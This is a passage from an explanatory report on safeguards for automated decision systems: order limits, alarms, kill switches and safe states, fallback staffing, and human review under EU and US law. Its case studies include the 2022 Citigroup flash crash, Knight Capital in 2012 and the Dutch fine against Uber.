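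Settings also go out of date. ESMA expects firms to test their controls before use and again after a major market change or an incident that casts doubt on the controls. Firms should also count how often each control triggers. If a warning appears all day, its limit is probably too tight, and traders will learn to ignore the warning.

### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' order controls in 2024 because of a flash crash (a sudden fall and recovery in prices) in Nordic markets in May 2022. Orders from Citigroup's London securities business caused the crash. Two British regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) is the main account.

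On the morning of 2 May 2022, a British bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order screen had one box for the dollar value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of 349 stock orders worth $444 billion.

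The trader checked a field that normally showed the basket's value. But the data feed behind it was down, and the system had substituted a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, close enough to the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the true total, but the trader did not look at them.

A window then appeared with 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings with a single command, without scrolling through them. One of these was for baskets above $100 million, but because the feed had failed, it showed only that the total could not be found. A final window showed the total of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

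| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Began trading, then automatically suspended | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | About $25 billion |

The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed a position growing in the wrong direction and cancelled the remaining orders, 14 minutes after trading began. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million. The loss could have been far larger, but the algorithm was designed to spread the sale over the whole day, so most of the basket was still unsold when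 the trader cancelled.

The hard blocks let so much through because they applied to each stock, not to the whole basket. The limit was $2 billion per stock, while the average order in the mistaken basket was worth about $1.3 billion. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on whole baskets since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, but nobody had introduced it in London. The London system also had a hard limit on order size, set at 95% of a stock's average daily trading, but it did not cover orders sent through the algorithm. The FCA concluded that either control would have stopped the entire basket.

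Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. It suspended only eight orders. Staff had raised the control's threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since.

Monitoring failed as well. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate any of 284 alerts about large orders. Its staff were busy phoning colleagues and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, and that team raised the incident by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. The PRA also found that Citigroup had tested each system separately but never how an order flowed through all of them. The regulator had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls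 since 2018.

Within two weeks, Citigroup added both missing hard blocks, cut the limit per stock from $2 billion to $250 million, and returned the price threshold to 5%.

The failed data feed disabled two safeguards, the value on the screen and the warning about the basket. A control that cannot get the data it needs should block the action or use a substitute. The *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, which supervises American brokers, recommends using a substitute, such as the previous day's closing price when a live price is missing.

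### Caps, alarms and delays outside trading

A lender or a platform can adapt these controls. The equivalent of the execution throttle is a cap on adverse decisions per hour. Over an eight-hour day, the example lender receives about 62 applications an hour and refuses about 19 of them. It might set the cap at 40 refusals an hour. Suppose the credit agency's feed fails, and the model treats every applicant as having no credit history and refuses them all. The system would reach the cap in under 40 minutes, after refusing about 28 people whom it would normally have approved. If the system then stayed off until a named person restarted it, the wrongful refusals would stop there. If the cap reset every hour instead, the system would refuse 320 people over the full day, about 224 of them wrongly.

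When a platform bans an image, it could similarly cap how many matching posts its software removes until a second reviewer confirms the ban. In the Colombian cartoon case, such a cap would have limited removals automatically, without relying on somebody to act on the alert to Meta's engineers.

Caps catch sudden failures but miss slow ones. The payslip fault described earlier causes about 17 extra refusals a day, or two an hour, which would never reach a cap of 40. To catch faults like that, the lender needs an alarm that triggers when the refusal rate moves outside its normal range.

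The lender normally refuses 30% of applicants, or 150 of the day's 500, but the number varies by chance. If applications are independent of one another, the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of that variation, is

√(500 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 10.2

A band of two standard deviations either side of 150 refusals runs from 130 to 170. A band of three runs from 120 to 180, which is 24% to 36% of applicants. The table assumes 240 working days a year.

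| Band | False alarms a year | Chance of catching the payslip fault on any one day | Average wrongful refusals from the fault before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 to 170 | 11 | 35% | About 50 |
| 120 to 180 | 0.7 | 9% | About 190 |

The wider band rarely raises a false alarm, but it lets the fault cause three times the lender's monthly limit of 60 wrongful refusals. The narrower band usually catches the fault within three days but raises nearly one false alarm a month. That rate seems acceptable if each false alarm takes somebody an hour to investigate, but not if each shuts down lending for a day.

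Refusal rates also vary for reasons other than chance, such as paydays and advertising. If the true standard deviation were 15, even the wider band would give about ten false alarms a year. The lender should therefore set the band from its own daily records, which it can start collecting during shadow running.

The lender can do better by watching smaller groups. About 50 applications a day include the kind of payslip that the software misreads. Normally the lender refuses about 15 of them, but with the fault it would refuse about 32. An alarm set at 25 refusals would have a 98% chance of catching the fault on the first day. But nobody knows in advance which group to watch. If the lender watched 30 overlapping groups of this size, defined by region, employer, data source and so on, it would have about 17 false alarms a year.

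An alarm on a group's share of refusals can detect changes that leave the overall refusal rate unchanged. In the earlier example, an advertising campaign raised the self-employed share of refusals from 10% to 30%. If the lender refuses 150 people a day, it would expect 15 of them to be self-employed at the original share, and alarm limits set three standard deviations either side would be 4 and 26. The campaign would raise the number to 45 and trigger the alarm on the first day.

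Banks already use a related measure, the Population Stability Index, which Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) describe as widely used to check that the people a credit model scores still resemble those it was built on. The bank divides applicants into bands and compares the share in each band now, *a*, with the original share, *e*:

PSI = sum over all bands of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

If the self-employed share of applicants rose from 10% to 30%, the index would be 0.2 × ln 3 + (−0.2) × ln(0.7 / 0.9), or 0.27. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a major shift. The bank can calculate the index without waiting a year to see who repays. But a high value shows only that the applicants have changed, which does not mean that the decisions have got worse.

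Banks may also check their systems too rarely. *Monitoring your new account acquisition decisions*, from the credit bureau Experian, describes reports that follow trends over time rather than spikes from month to month. These reports help banks decide when to rebuild a model, but they are too slow to catch a problem like the payslip fault.

The last control delays actions that are hard to undo or replaces them with reversible ones. A trading firm has to block a bad order beforehand because it cannot recall a completed trade, but a lender can delay a refusal letter. If the example lender held each day's refusals overnight, a daily alarm would sound before any letters went out, and the lender could look for the fault and rerun the applications. An employer could hold rejection emails until a vacancy closed and compare selection ratios between groups before turning anyone away. A platform could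 hide a post and keep a copy instead of deleting it. These measures have drawbacks. For example, an applicant who needs a car on Monday would have one less day to look for another lender.

### Which controls the law requires

| Control | Trading | Credit, hiring and moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on individual actions | Required in the EU, UK and US | Engineering practice |
| Limits on the rate of actions | Message limits and throttles required in the EU and UK; price and size checks in the US can apply to single orders or short periods | Engineering practice |
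| Alarms | Required within five seconds in the EU and UK | The AI Act will require monitoring of high-risk credit and hiring systems, but sets no alarm band |
| Delay before an action that is hard to undo | Not specifically required, because blocks act before the order is sent | Engineering practice |

Even in trading, the law requires firms to have the control but lets them set its level. For American banks, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which is not law, says independent experts should challenge a model throughout its life, including during ongoing monitoring. A lender with no daily alarm would therefore not break any specific rule on alarms, although a regulator might cite the gap as evidence of poor monitoring.

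### Too tight or too loose

Critics can argue that such limits have no good setting. A tight limit blocks legitimate activity, most often in unusual conditions, when people may need the system most. After a terrorist attack, for example, thousands of users might upload the same video, and a cap on removals would delay removals that the platform ought to make. A loose limit avoids this but might never stop anything.

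Citigroup's records support part of this objection. Staff loosened the price control for a sensible reason, but the loosened control did little when the bank needed it. FINRA describes the same pattern among American brokers. Some set limits that were unreasonable for their business, and some failed to ensure that temporary increases were reversed. Others left whole types of order out of their price checks. FINRA recommends a formal process for approving temporary changes and returning limits to their original values.

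But the case also shows that even a loose limit can stop a gross error. The $4 billion basket block that Citigroup later introduced in London is 69 times the sale the trader intended, so it would rarely interfere with real business. The mistaken basket was 111 times that limit. Limits are harder to set for errors that look almost normal, like the payslip fault. For those, a warning or a short delay is safer than a hard block, because a false alarm then does less harm.

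The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. It found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten, but weaknesses in how some firms ran them. Some had not clearly defined who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff understood them poorly. The FCA required formal assurances of progress from two of the firms, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

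For Finland's part of the ESMA review, the Financial Supervisory Authority's *Thematic assessment on pre-trade controls implemented by investment service providers* (2025) similarly reports that firms generally had the required controls, but that compliance staff at some of them appeared to have no role. At one firm, risk management had no role either, which left the traders to deal with the alerts.

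These findings rest largely on firms' own accounts, and they cover whether controls exist and who runs them. Neither ESMA's briefing nor the FCA's review reports how many sound orders the controls blocked or how many accidents they prevented, so the drawbacks of a tight limit remain mostly a matter of opinion. The trigger counts that ESMA wants firms to keep could help measure those drawbacks if firms also recorded whether each blocked order was really a mistake. The example lender could likewise count its alarms from the first day and record whether each one pointed to a real problem.

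## Stopping the system safely

After a cap or an alarm catches a fault, someone may have to stop the system, and stopping it can also cause harm. A lender's applicants get no answer, a platform that switches off its filter leaves harmful posts up, and a trading firm that cancels all its orders still owns what it has already bought. The system is in a safe state when it has stopped making decisions and stopping it does no serious harm. To reach a safe state, an organisation usually needs a fallback, which is a procedure for handling cases while the system is off.

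Robot engineers face the same difficulty. Cutting the power makes most factory machines safe, but it makes a walking robot fall over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a robot is safe only when it stands still and balanced, which takes both power and working software.

### What the law requires of a stop

From 2 December 2027, providers of high-risk hiring and credit systems in the EU will have to make them stoppable. Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to intervene in it or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

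The Act does not define a safe state, and it requires these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate". In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), interprets the clause as requiring a mechanism to deactivate the system, a procedure for doing so, or both. A provider can build a stop button but cannot supply the loan officers who take over when it is used. The Act lets providers meet part of the duty by identifying measures for the deployer to carry out, so a provider may only describe a fallback in its instructions and leave the lender to set it up.

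The European standards bodies are still working on the detail. They first planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in one document, prEN 18229-1. Part 1 now covers only logging, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and human oversight has moved to Part 3. The German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on the transition to a safe state, on how much time people have to react, and on systems for which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. DIN took public comments on the draft until 7 October 2026.

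In EU trading law, Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader, desk or client each order came from, so that it can cancel one faulty algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

Article 14 of RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and to have another way to manage the orders and positions that remain. The firm must plan for the loss of systems, staff, premises or suppliers, and write a policy on when to use the kill functionality. It must also test these arrangements every year and train staff in them.

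ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a firm with several trading systems to use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single button that cancels everything, as long as one decision can lead to the immediate withdrawal of all its orders or any subset of them. If a firm does have a single button, ESMA expects gradual procedures around it, because withdrawing all orders at once could disturb the market.

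Trading venues need their own kill function. Under the EU rules in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions*, a venue must be able to suspend a member's access. It must also be able to cancel a member's orders if the member asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or if the venue or a regulator has suspended the member.

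### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, is the standard example of a firm that could not stop its own system. The main account of its failure is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, received customers' orders and split them into child orders for the exchanges. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for retail investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code for it. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, without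 retesting the function. From then on, Power Peg would send child orders endlessly if anything switched it on.

The SEC gave times to the minute for only some of the events. The last column of the table below includes the US market access rule, which already applied to Knight in 2012, and European requirements that did not exist then.

| Time | What happened | What could have interrupted it |
|---|---|---|
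| 2005 | Knight moves the counter and does not retest Power Peg | A new test after a material change, as EU rules now require |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician copies the new code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody notices the omission | A second technician's check of the release |
| 8:01 a.m., 1 August | An internal system starts sending staff emails about SMARS with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 before the market opens, and nobody acts on them | Live alerts to staff whose job is to respond (Article 16 of RTS 6) |
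| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending endless child orders | A block on duplicate orders (market access rule) or an execution throttle (Article 15 of RTS 6) |
| At the opening | Senior staff see large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the orders continue | A capital limit for the whole firm that blocks orders automatically (market access rule) |
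| Over the next 45 minutes | Technology staff look for the fault while the router keeps trading, and one attempted repair spreads it | A written rule on when to disconnect, and a shutdown plan (Article 14 of RTS 6) |
| About 10:15 a.m. | The orders stop, and Knight is left with billions of dollars of unwanted positions | A plan for managing open positions (Article 14 of RTS 6), which could have limited the loss but not undone the trades |

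Staff tried to fix the problem by going back to the previous version, a common and often good response to a bad release. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. But the previous version still contained Power Peg, and customers' orders were still arriving with the flag that switched it on, so those seven servers began to do what the eighth had been doing.

Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 1,500 a second. It was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of other shares that it had sold without owning. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors got better or worse prices than they should have. Knight lost over $460 million, slightly more than the $440 million it first announced. In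 October 2013 the SEC announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

A kill function that only cancelled orders would not have saved Knight, because the router would have kept sending new ones. Knight had to disconnect the router from the market, and the SEC found that Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to do so. One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit, but Knight had not applied this safeguard to the router.

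### Three ways to stop

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, explains them. The standard does not cover lending or trading software, so the last two columns apply the categories by analogy.

| Category | Machine | Example lender | Trading firm |
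|---|---|---|---|
| 0: immediate cut | Loses power at once and stops uncontrolled | Cuts the system off in the middle of whatever it is doing | Disconnects the algorithm from the market |
| 1: controlled stop, then cut | Brakes under power, then loses it | Takes no new applications, saves the files in progress, holds the letters, then shuts down | Cancels orders and reduces positions in an orderly way, then shuts down |
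| 2: controlled stop, power kept on | Brakes and stands still with power on | Keeps scoring applications but cannot approve or refuse anyone | Opens no new positions but keeps managing the risk of existing ones |

An immediate cut suits a fault like Knight's, where every second adds to the damage, but it can leave cases half finished. If the example lender cut the power while the system was writing a batch of decisions, some applicants might have a refusal on file but no letter, and others a letter but no record. A controlled stop avoids this but takes longer, and it relies on the faulty system still working well enough to shut itself down.

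When a lender's system has a fault, it is often best to keep the system on, but the lender must remove its permission to issue decisions. Staff then make the decisions while engineers watch how the system scores the same applications, which helps them find the fault. Telling staff to ignore the system's output is not enough, because a scheduled job might still send the decision letters. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a draft framework for robots, similarly treats withdrawing a machine's authority to act as a separate step from physically stopping it.

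Emergency stops on machines generally have to end with the power off. According to *Physical AI*, the standard allows an exception when keeping the power on prevents additional hazards and something monitors that the machine is standing still. The lender could likewise keep a stopped system on only if somebody confirms, say every hour, that no decisions have gone out.

### The safe state in each field

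A trading firm has stopped a faulty algorithm safely when it has cancelled the algorithm's unexecuted orders and a named person is managing the remaining positions by other means. Cancelling the orders alone can leave the firm exposed to losses. Suppose it has bought €20 million of shares and has orders waiting to sell index futures of the same value, so that a gain on the futures would offset a fall in the shares. If it cancels those orders, it still holds the shares without that protection, and a 3% fall in their price would cost it €600,000. Selling the shares at once might push the price down and make the loss worse.

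In a lender's safe state, every open application goes to staff and nobody is refused because of the stop. The lender should also check what else depends on the software. If the same system pays out approved loans, a complete shutdown would leave borrowers unable to pay for cars they have already agreed to buy.

An employer can hold back rejections, since a candidate who hears a week late has usually lost less than one wrongly turned away. The employer also has to pause the vacancy or choose candidates in some other way. Otherwise, recruiters could fill it by interviewing only the people the system recommended before the stop, and everyone else would still be rejected. One recruiter reading 15 applications a day would need 160 working days to read the 2,400 that a typical pymetrics position drew, so the employer might have to read a random sample.

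Content moderation has no completely safe state. In the earlier example of 10 million posts, switching the filter off would leave up the 9,900 bad posts it would have caught. Blocking every post until the filter works again would also keep 9,990,000 lawful ones off the platform. There are too many posts for people to take over the filter's work.

Stopping only the faulty part usually does the least harm. In the Colombian cartoon case, Meta could have removed one image from one bank and left the rest of its matching software running. If a broad filter that judges new posts is faulty, the platform could switch it off but keep removing exact copies of material that people have confirmed as illegal. It could also slow the spread of new posts from strangers and send users' reports to reviewers, with threats to life first. Some harmful posts would still get through. The platform should decide in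 advance which kinds it would accept for a few hours, because staff will have no time to debate this during an incident.

### Stopping the example lender, step by step

The lender already has two possible triggers for a stop, a cap of 40 refusals an hour and a daily alarm on the refusal rate. Eide and Holt argue that a trigger with many false alarms should lead only to a response that causes little disruption. The lender would almost never reach the hourly cap by chance, so it can let the cap stop the system automatically. The narrower daily alarm, which gives a false alarm about once a month, should only hold that day's letters. Losing contact with the monitoring software should also count as a trigger. The robot that Ding and colleagues tested stops if it loses the signal from its safety controller.

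A person must also have the authority to stop the system without asking anyone. If there were no cap and the credit agency's feed failed, causing the system to refuse everybody, each hour spent looking for a manager would add about 44 wrongful refusals. An unnecessary one-hour stop would leave about 25 files waiting, given the staffing described below. Since a mistaken stop does much less harm, the lender should let any duty supervisor order one and promise not to punish those who turn out to be wrong.

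The halt has to stop everything the system does. At the example lender, this means new decisions, letters in the print queue, automatic emails and overnight batch jobs. Someone then checks from outside the system that nothing is still going out, for instance by submitting a test application.

Staff next take over the cases in progress, including refusals that the system has decided but not sent. They restart half-processed files from the applicant's original documents, because the fault may have damaged the copy in the database. For letters already sent, the lender lists everyone the fault could have affected, so that it can reopen those decisions later. The fallback then begins, and loan officers decide new applications.

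Before anyone attempts a repair, the lender copies the model version, the cut-off, the input data and the logs to preserve the evidence. The draft logging standard would require a provider whose system could cause irreversible harm to provide for logs that last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. CEN defines traceability under the AI Act as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs might be too short for an applicant who first complains after a year.

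Restarting should be harder than stopping. Ding and colleagues' robot stays still until an operator has removed the cause of the stop and acknowledged it on a control panel, because machine safety standards forbid an automatic restart. *Physical AI* adds that reaching a safe state does not show that the machine can finish its task. A lender that has stopped the wrongful refusals may still have thousands of misread payslips in its database, which would cause more wrongful refusals as soon as the software restarted.

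The lender could require two signatures for a restart, one from the engineer who made the repair and one from someone in risk management who took no part in it. Eide and Holt propose that every confirmed failure become a required case in later tests. The lender would therefore add the misread payslips to the fixed set of reviewed applications on which it tests every new version.

### How long the fallback can last

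Suppose the lender has 20 staff who can take over. They are out of practice and have no score to guide them, so each decides 15 applications a day, compared with 25 for a full-time loan officer. Together they decide 300 of the 500 applications that arrive each day, so the queue grows by 200 a day. After a five-day stop, 1,000 people are waiting. To keep up at this pace, the lender would need 34 staff.

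The lender may not need them if it can leave part of the system running. If the fault produces only wrongful refusals, the lender can let automatic approvals continue and send every proposed refusal to staff. Staff would then review 150 files on a normal day and about 167 with the payslip fault, well within the 300 they can handle. This works only if the lender knows that the fault cannot also cause wrongful approvals. A partial stop wouldn't help if the credit agency's feed failed, because the system would propose to refuse all 500.

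The staged rollout that worked at launch would lengthen the queue if repeated after a stop. If the repaired system decides 5% of applications for a week and 25% for another week, staff and software together would still decide fewer than the 500 applications that arrive each day, and the queue would grow from 1,000 to 2,250.

| Share of new applications the system decides | Decisions a day, with staff | Change in the queue each day |
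|---|---|---|
| 5% | 325 | +175 |
| 25% | 425 | +75 |
| 40% | 500 | 0 |
| 50% | 550 | −50 |
| 100% | 800 | −300 |

A better plan is for the lender to test automatic approvals and, once it has found them sound, restart them while staff check every refusal. Staff would have 150 refusals to check each day, leaving time for another 150 files from the queue. They would clear the 1,000 queued files in about seven working days.

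Legal deadlines continue to run during a stop. In the United States, a lender generally has to tell applicants its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A five-day stop stays well within this limit if staff take the oldest files first. The last person to join the queue would wait between three and four working days, even if the system stayed off. If the stop continued, anyone who applied more than about six weeks into it would wait more than 30 days. Some applicants would reach the limit much sooner if staff picked out the easy files and left the hard ones.

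The US rules excuse a late notice caused by a genuine computer error, but only if the lender had procedures reasonably designed to avoid such errors. A lender with no fallback would struggle to show that it had them. In the EU, when someone uses their GDPR right to ask for human intervention, the lender should normally tell them within a month what it has done. The same 20 staff would probably have to handle those requests too.

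### Stopping a system that someone else runs

The example lender's provider may also run the model on its own servers. ESMA expects trading firms to have outsourcing contracts that let them suspend a supplier's algorithm without the supplier's consent. The AI Act does not specify contract terms in this way, so a lender should write the power to suspend the model into its contract with the provider.

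A contractual right to stop the system is not much use unless the lender also has the technical means to do so. If every application goes straight from the lender's website to the provider, the lender can stop the system only by closing the website or telephoning the provider. It needs its own switch between the website and the provider, which sends applications to staff instead. It also needs its own copy of the files. If the only copy is on the provider's servers, cutting the connection stops the faulty decisions but also prevents loan officers from reading the files.

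The provider can also stop the system without the lender's consent, because of a fault, a cyberattack or bankruptcy. RTS 6 requires trading firms to plan for the loss of an outside supplier. A lender without such a plan might face its first long stop at a time it did not choose. If the provider served several lenders, they would all need extra loan officers at the same time.

### Drills

The figure of 15 files a day is a guess until the lender tests it. If each person manages only ten, the queue after five days is 1,500 rather than 1,000. The lender could switch the system off for half a day each year, without warning most of the staff. It could measure the time from the trigger to the last automatic decision, how many files each person completes and how many of their decisions a second officer would reverse.

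The drill should include a day when key people are away, as they were when Citigroup's mistaken basket reached the market. The lender should also repeat the drill whenever it changes the stopping mechanism.

A drill can cause an accident too. In October 2011, according to the SEC, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise. On Monday morning one of its desks was still using that data to generate prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that one system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons. The router failed ten months later.

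### Halting a whole market

Exchanges can also halt all trading at once. US exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If the fall reaches 20%, trading stops for the rest of the day.

Supporters say a trading halt gives people time to read the news, check their systems and find the money to buy. Critics reply that traders who expect a halt will hurry to sell before it locks them in, pushing the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen et al., 2024) models it. In the model, investors who have borrowed to buy shares cannot adjust their positions during a halt, so they sell as one approaches. The possibility of a halt therefore makes prices more volatile and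 the market more likely to reach the threshold.

China's experience in January 2016 fits the critics' case. A new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market fell 5% soon after it opened, reopened after the pause and reached 7% within a couple of minutes. The exchanges closed after less than 15 minutes of actual trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days, and cited the magnet effect.

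The American evidence is more favourable. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic, and the index did not go on to reach 13% on any of them. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. But the exchanges were judging their own mechanism, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without it. Three of the four halts also came within about five minutes of the opening, which left little time for a magnet effect to show.

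The contrast may be partly due to the gap between the thresholds for pausing trading and closing the market. In China the gap was only two percentage points, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the pause had good reason to do it immediately. In the United States the gap between the first halt and the closure is 13 points. Prices in China were also falling for other reasons, so one week of trading is not enough to show how much of the rush the rule caused.

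## Human review before a decision takes effect

Stopping the system helps when one fault affects many cases, but it doesn't help the 70 or so good applicants a month whom the example lender's system marks for refusal even when it is working normally. The usual safeguard for them is a loan officer who reviews each proposed refusal before the letter goes out. If that review is genuine, the law may treat the refusal as the officer's decision, which frees the lender from some of its duties. The lender therefore has a reason to assign an officer to every file even if the officers never catch an error.

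### When a decision counts as a person's

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a lender can't avoid the restriction by having an employee approve decisions without reviewing them. The person's involvement has to be more than a token gesture. They need the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. British law now uses a similar test, "meaningful human involvement".

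The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the same approach in 2023, in a case several drivers brought against Uber. Uber said its staff had reviewed the fraud accusations before it deactivated the drivers' accounts, but the court held that the staff's part in the decisions was little more than symbolic.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole when it ruled in SCHUFA that a credit agency's score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. SCHUFA had argued that it only provided information and that the lender made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court was worried that counting only the lender's step would leave a gap in protection, because Article 22 would not apply to the agency and the lender would not know enough about the score to explain it.

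The ruling was about a score from an outside agency, but its reasoning seems to apply equally to a score a lender produces itself. If the example lender's officers sign every refusal and almost never depart from the score, a court might still treat the refusals as automated. However, officers would also agree with the score almost every time if it were very accurate and they checked it carefully.

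### The tests in California and Colorado

According to Zweifel-Keegan, California exempts decisions with real human involvement if the reviewer can interpret the output, analyses it alongside the other evidence, and can change the result. A recruiter who understands the score but has no time to read the CV would meet the first condition but not the second.

Rule 6.2 of Colorado's November 2026 rules presumes that a score influenced the decision once the employer has reviewed the score. Staney quotes an example from Rule 6.3, in which a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score while deciding, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the interviews and the work samples studied. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot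 rebut the presumption.

The rules also list what counts as evidence. The employer can show that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, had the time reasonably necessary to do so, and had the authority and expertise to decide differently. It can also point to a decision that went against the output.

The state had considered a stricter version. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of a trivial factor, the only kind of influence the Act does not cover. Under the first, an output would not be trivial merely because other factors mattered more. Under the second, it would be trivial unless it was a substantial factor. The adopted list of evidence resembles the one that accompanied the second definition, but adds a requirement of enough time.

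| | GDPR Article 22 | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes it a person's decision | Involvement that is more than a token gesture, by someone able to change the result | A reviewer who can interpret the output, does analyse it and can change the decision | Evidence that the output was at most a trivial factor |
| If the reviewer saw the score | Not decisive | Expected, since the reviewer has to analyse it | The state presumes that it influenced the decision |
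| A recruiter confirms 150 rejections in an hour | Automated | Automated | Covered by the Act |
| A recruiter reads every CV, has enough time and can disagree | Probably the recruiter's | The recruiter's | Outside the Act, if the employer kept evidence of the review |

An employer operating in both California and Colorado could ask recruiters to record their own view of each candidate before they see the score, and to explain any change of mind afterwards. Recruiters would then analyse the output, as California requires, and leave evidence of independent judgement for Colorado. The Department of Law's August draft expressly listed a judgement recorded beforehand as evidence against the presumption.

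Colorado's rules also cover decisions about existing customers. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the definition of financial services expressly includes loan servicing and debt collection. If the example lender used a score to decide which late payers could have more time, it would have to consider human review there too.

### The Uber fine

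The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the largest GDPR penalty so far for automated decisions. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. According to the Dutch data protection authority, it deactivated accounts permanently if the low ratings continued. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

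A French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, took complaints from 171 drivers to the French regulator. Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority handled the case. It found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about them. It fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest fine under the GDPR after Meta's €1.2 billion.

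Uber disputes both the facts and the amount of the fine. *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Uber's defence that suspensions were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) instead reports Uber as saying that it *no longer* permanently deactivates accounts by automated means alone, which would imply that it once did. Uber also said that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest a suspension. The Dutch authority accepts that the violations have stopped. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment.

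Uber's systems flagged some drivers for taking detours to inflate fares and others for accepting trips they did not mean to complete. There is a real argument for suspending drivers before a person reviews their cases, because a dishonest driver could overcharge more passengers in the meantime. But an honest driver suspended for a week loses a week's earnings, even if Uber restores the account afterwards, so even a reversible suspension is not a mild measure for someone who cannot afford to wait.

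### What the AI Act asks of the design

Adding a human reviewer can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the system is still subject to the AI Act. Article 14 of the Act, which will apply to high-risk hiring and credit systems, covers systems that only advise a person as well as those that decide alone. The provider must design the system, including suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

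Apart from the power to stop the system, the version on the European Commission's page lists four things that the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
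- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.

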